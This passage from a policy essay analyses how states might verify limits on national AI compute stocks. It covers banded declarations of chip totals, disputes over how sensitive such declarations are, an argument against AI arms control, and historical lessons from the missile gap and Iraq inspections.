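One of the boundaries between bands should fall at the agreed limit. If the agreement limited each country to 4 million H100e, these bands would show which countries were complying. If the limit were 3 million, a declaration of 2–4 million would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of compliance only from 52 to 58 per cent. Two bands, one below 3 million and one above, would show whether the country was complying while revealing about one bit of information. Bands can also be too wide to be useful. If the agreement used a band of 1–10 million, modelled on the convention's tenfold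 ranges, China's declaration would reveal nothing, so it would not help in checking a limit of 4 million.

Bands hide less when a country reports regularly. At 90 per cent annual growth, a country moves up a band about every 13 months. If it reports quarterly, its stock grows by about 17 per cent between reports, so when a report first shows that the stock has passed 4 million, a rival knows it is between 4 and 4.7 million. The time between two crossings also gives a fair estimate of the growth rate. Annual reports, random noise or a delay before publication would make both estimates less precise, but each would also make it harder to detect a violation in time.

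How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political choice. According to Daley, by early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. No expert had calculated either number. The two countries failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. Negotiators on AI could have a similar argument over whether to report compute totals to within 5 per cent or a factor of two.

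### The dispute over sensitivity

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do. A record of use could contain a company's model weights and algorithms, which a competitor could use immediately, whereas a list of data centres is less directly useful. Baker and colleagues would still let states protect ownership declarations with the same confidentiality technology.

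Baker and colleagues' ranking is convincing if the main danger is theft, because a stolen chip count can't be run, unlike a stolen model. It is a less complete guide to strategic risk, because a precise national total could help Washington estimate smuggling or the output of Chinese factories. Daley worries that even aggregate reports become revealing when there are many of them. The timing of a laboratory's reports could show how often it runs large experiments, and records of when chips were available could show how reliable a country's computing is. This doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, who compare types of declaration rather than single reports with long series.

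Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a much broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research organisation. They reject counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons, arguing that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count. They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law, so the United States would give away accurate information and receive false information in return. They want Washington to restrict China's access to chips, software and talent instead of negotiating. According to a note at the end of the paper, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section that argues against counting and capping, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

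They are right that a hardware total doesn't show what anyone is using the hardware for. But their conclusion that computing time doesn't lend itself to inspections or ceilings fits poorly with the strict controls they want on hardware, cloud access and the chips already in China. The US government would need good estimates of China's chips to know whether those controls were working. Their claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible is also stronger than the evidence. Harack and colleagues agree that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but think states could do so after about five years of serious effort.

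Other writers want governments to have more information. Zakaria wants Washington to improve its estimate of China's compute, without asking Beijing, by making cloud companies identify their customers. Daley's case for warning depends on both governments agreeing to share. International bodies have also tried publishing military data. According to World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*, the League of Nations issued an armaments yearbook and statistics on military spending, and the last yearbook came out in the summer of 1940, while the German army was overrunning France. Publishing statistics didn't prevent that war, but secrecy wouldn't necessarily have been better.

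### The missile gap and the cost of secrecy

Refusing to declare a total is also risky, because rivals may overestimate it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

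In June 1961, the United States still officially estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers. By September, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four. The United States was far ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

An honest Soviet declaration in 1959 might have weakened the case for such a large American force, but it probably wouldn't have removed it, since Washington continued the build-up after learning that it was ahead. The declaration would have been dangerous for Moscow. The few Soviet launchers stood in the open and the missiles took hours to prepare, so a small total would have shown American planners that they might destroy the whole force in a first strike. In October 1961, a senior US defence official publicly described American superiority. Some historians think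 this exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

Iraq made a similar choice with worse results. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected Washington to use what inspectors learned to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion.

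Secrecy does the most harm when rivals greatly overestimate a country, and disclosure does the most harm when it exposes a weakness that they can exploit. The same country can face both problems, as the Soviet Union did. Declaring a total as a band could help with overestimation. If China had 1.9 million H100e and a cautious American planner assumed 4.8 million, a credible declaration of 1–2 million would reduce the planner's worst case by 58 per cent, to 2 million.

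A scare on the scale of the missile gap is less likely over chips alone. The low end of the June 1961 estimate was about twelve times the true number of Soviet launchers, while the high end of the outside range for China's compute is 2.7 times the low end. A future panic is more likely to concern a secret model or a hidden military cluster. To calm that kind of fear, a government would have to disclose more than its national total.
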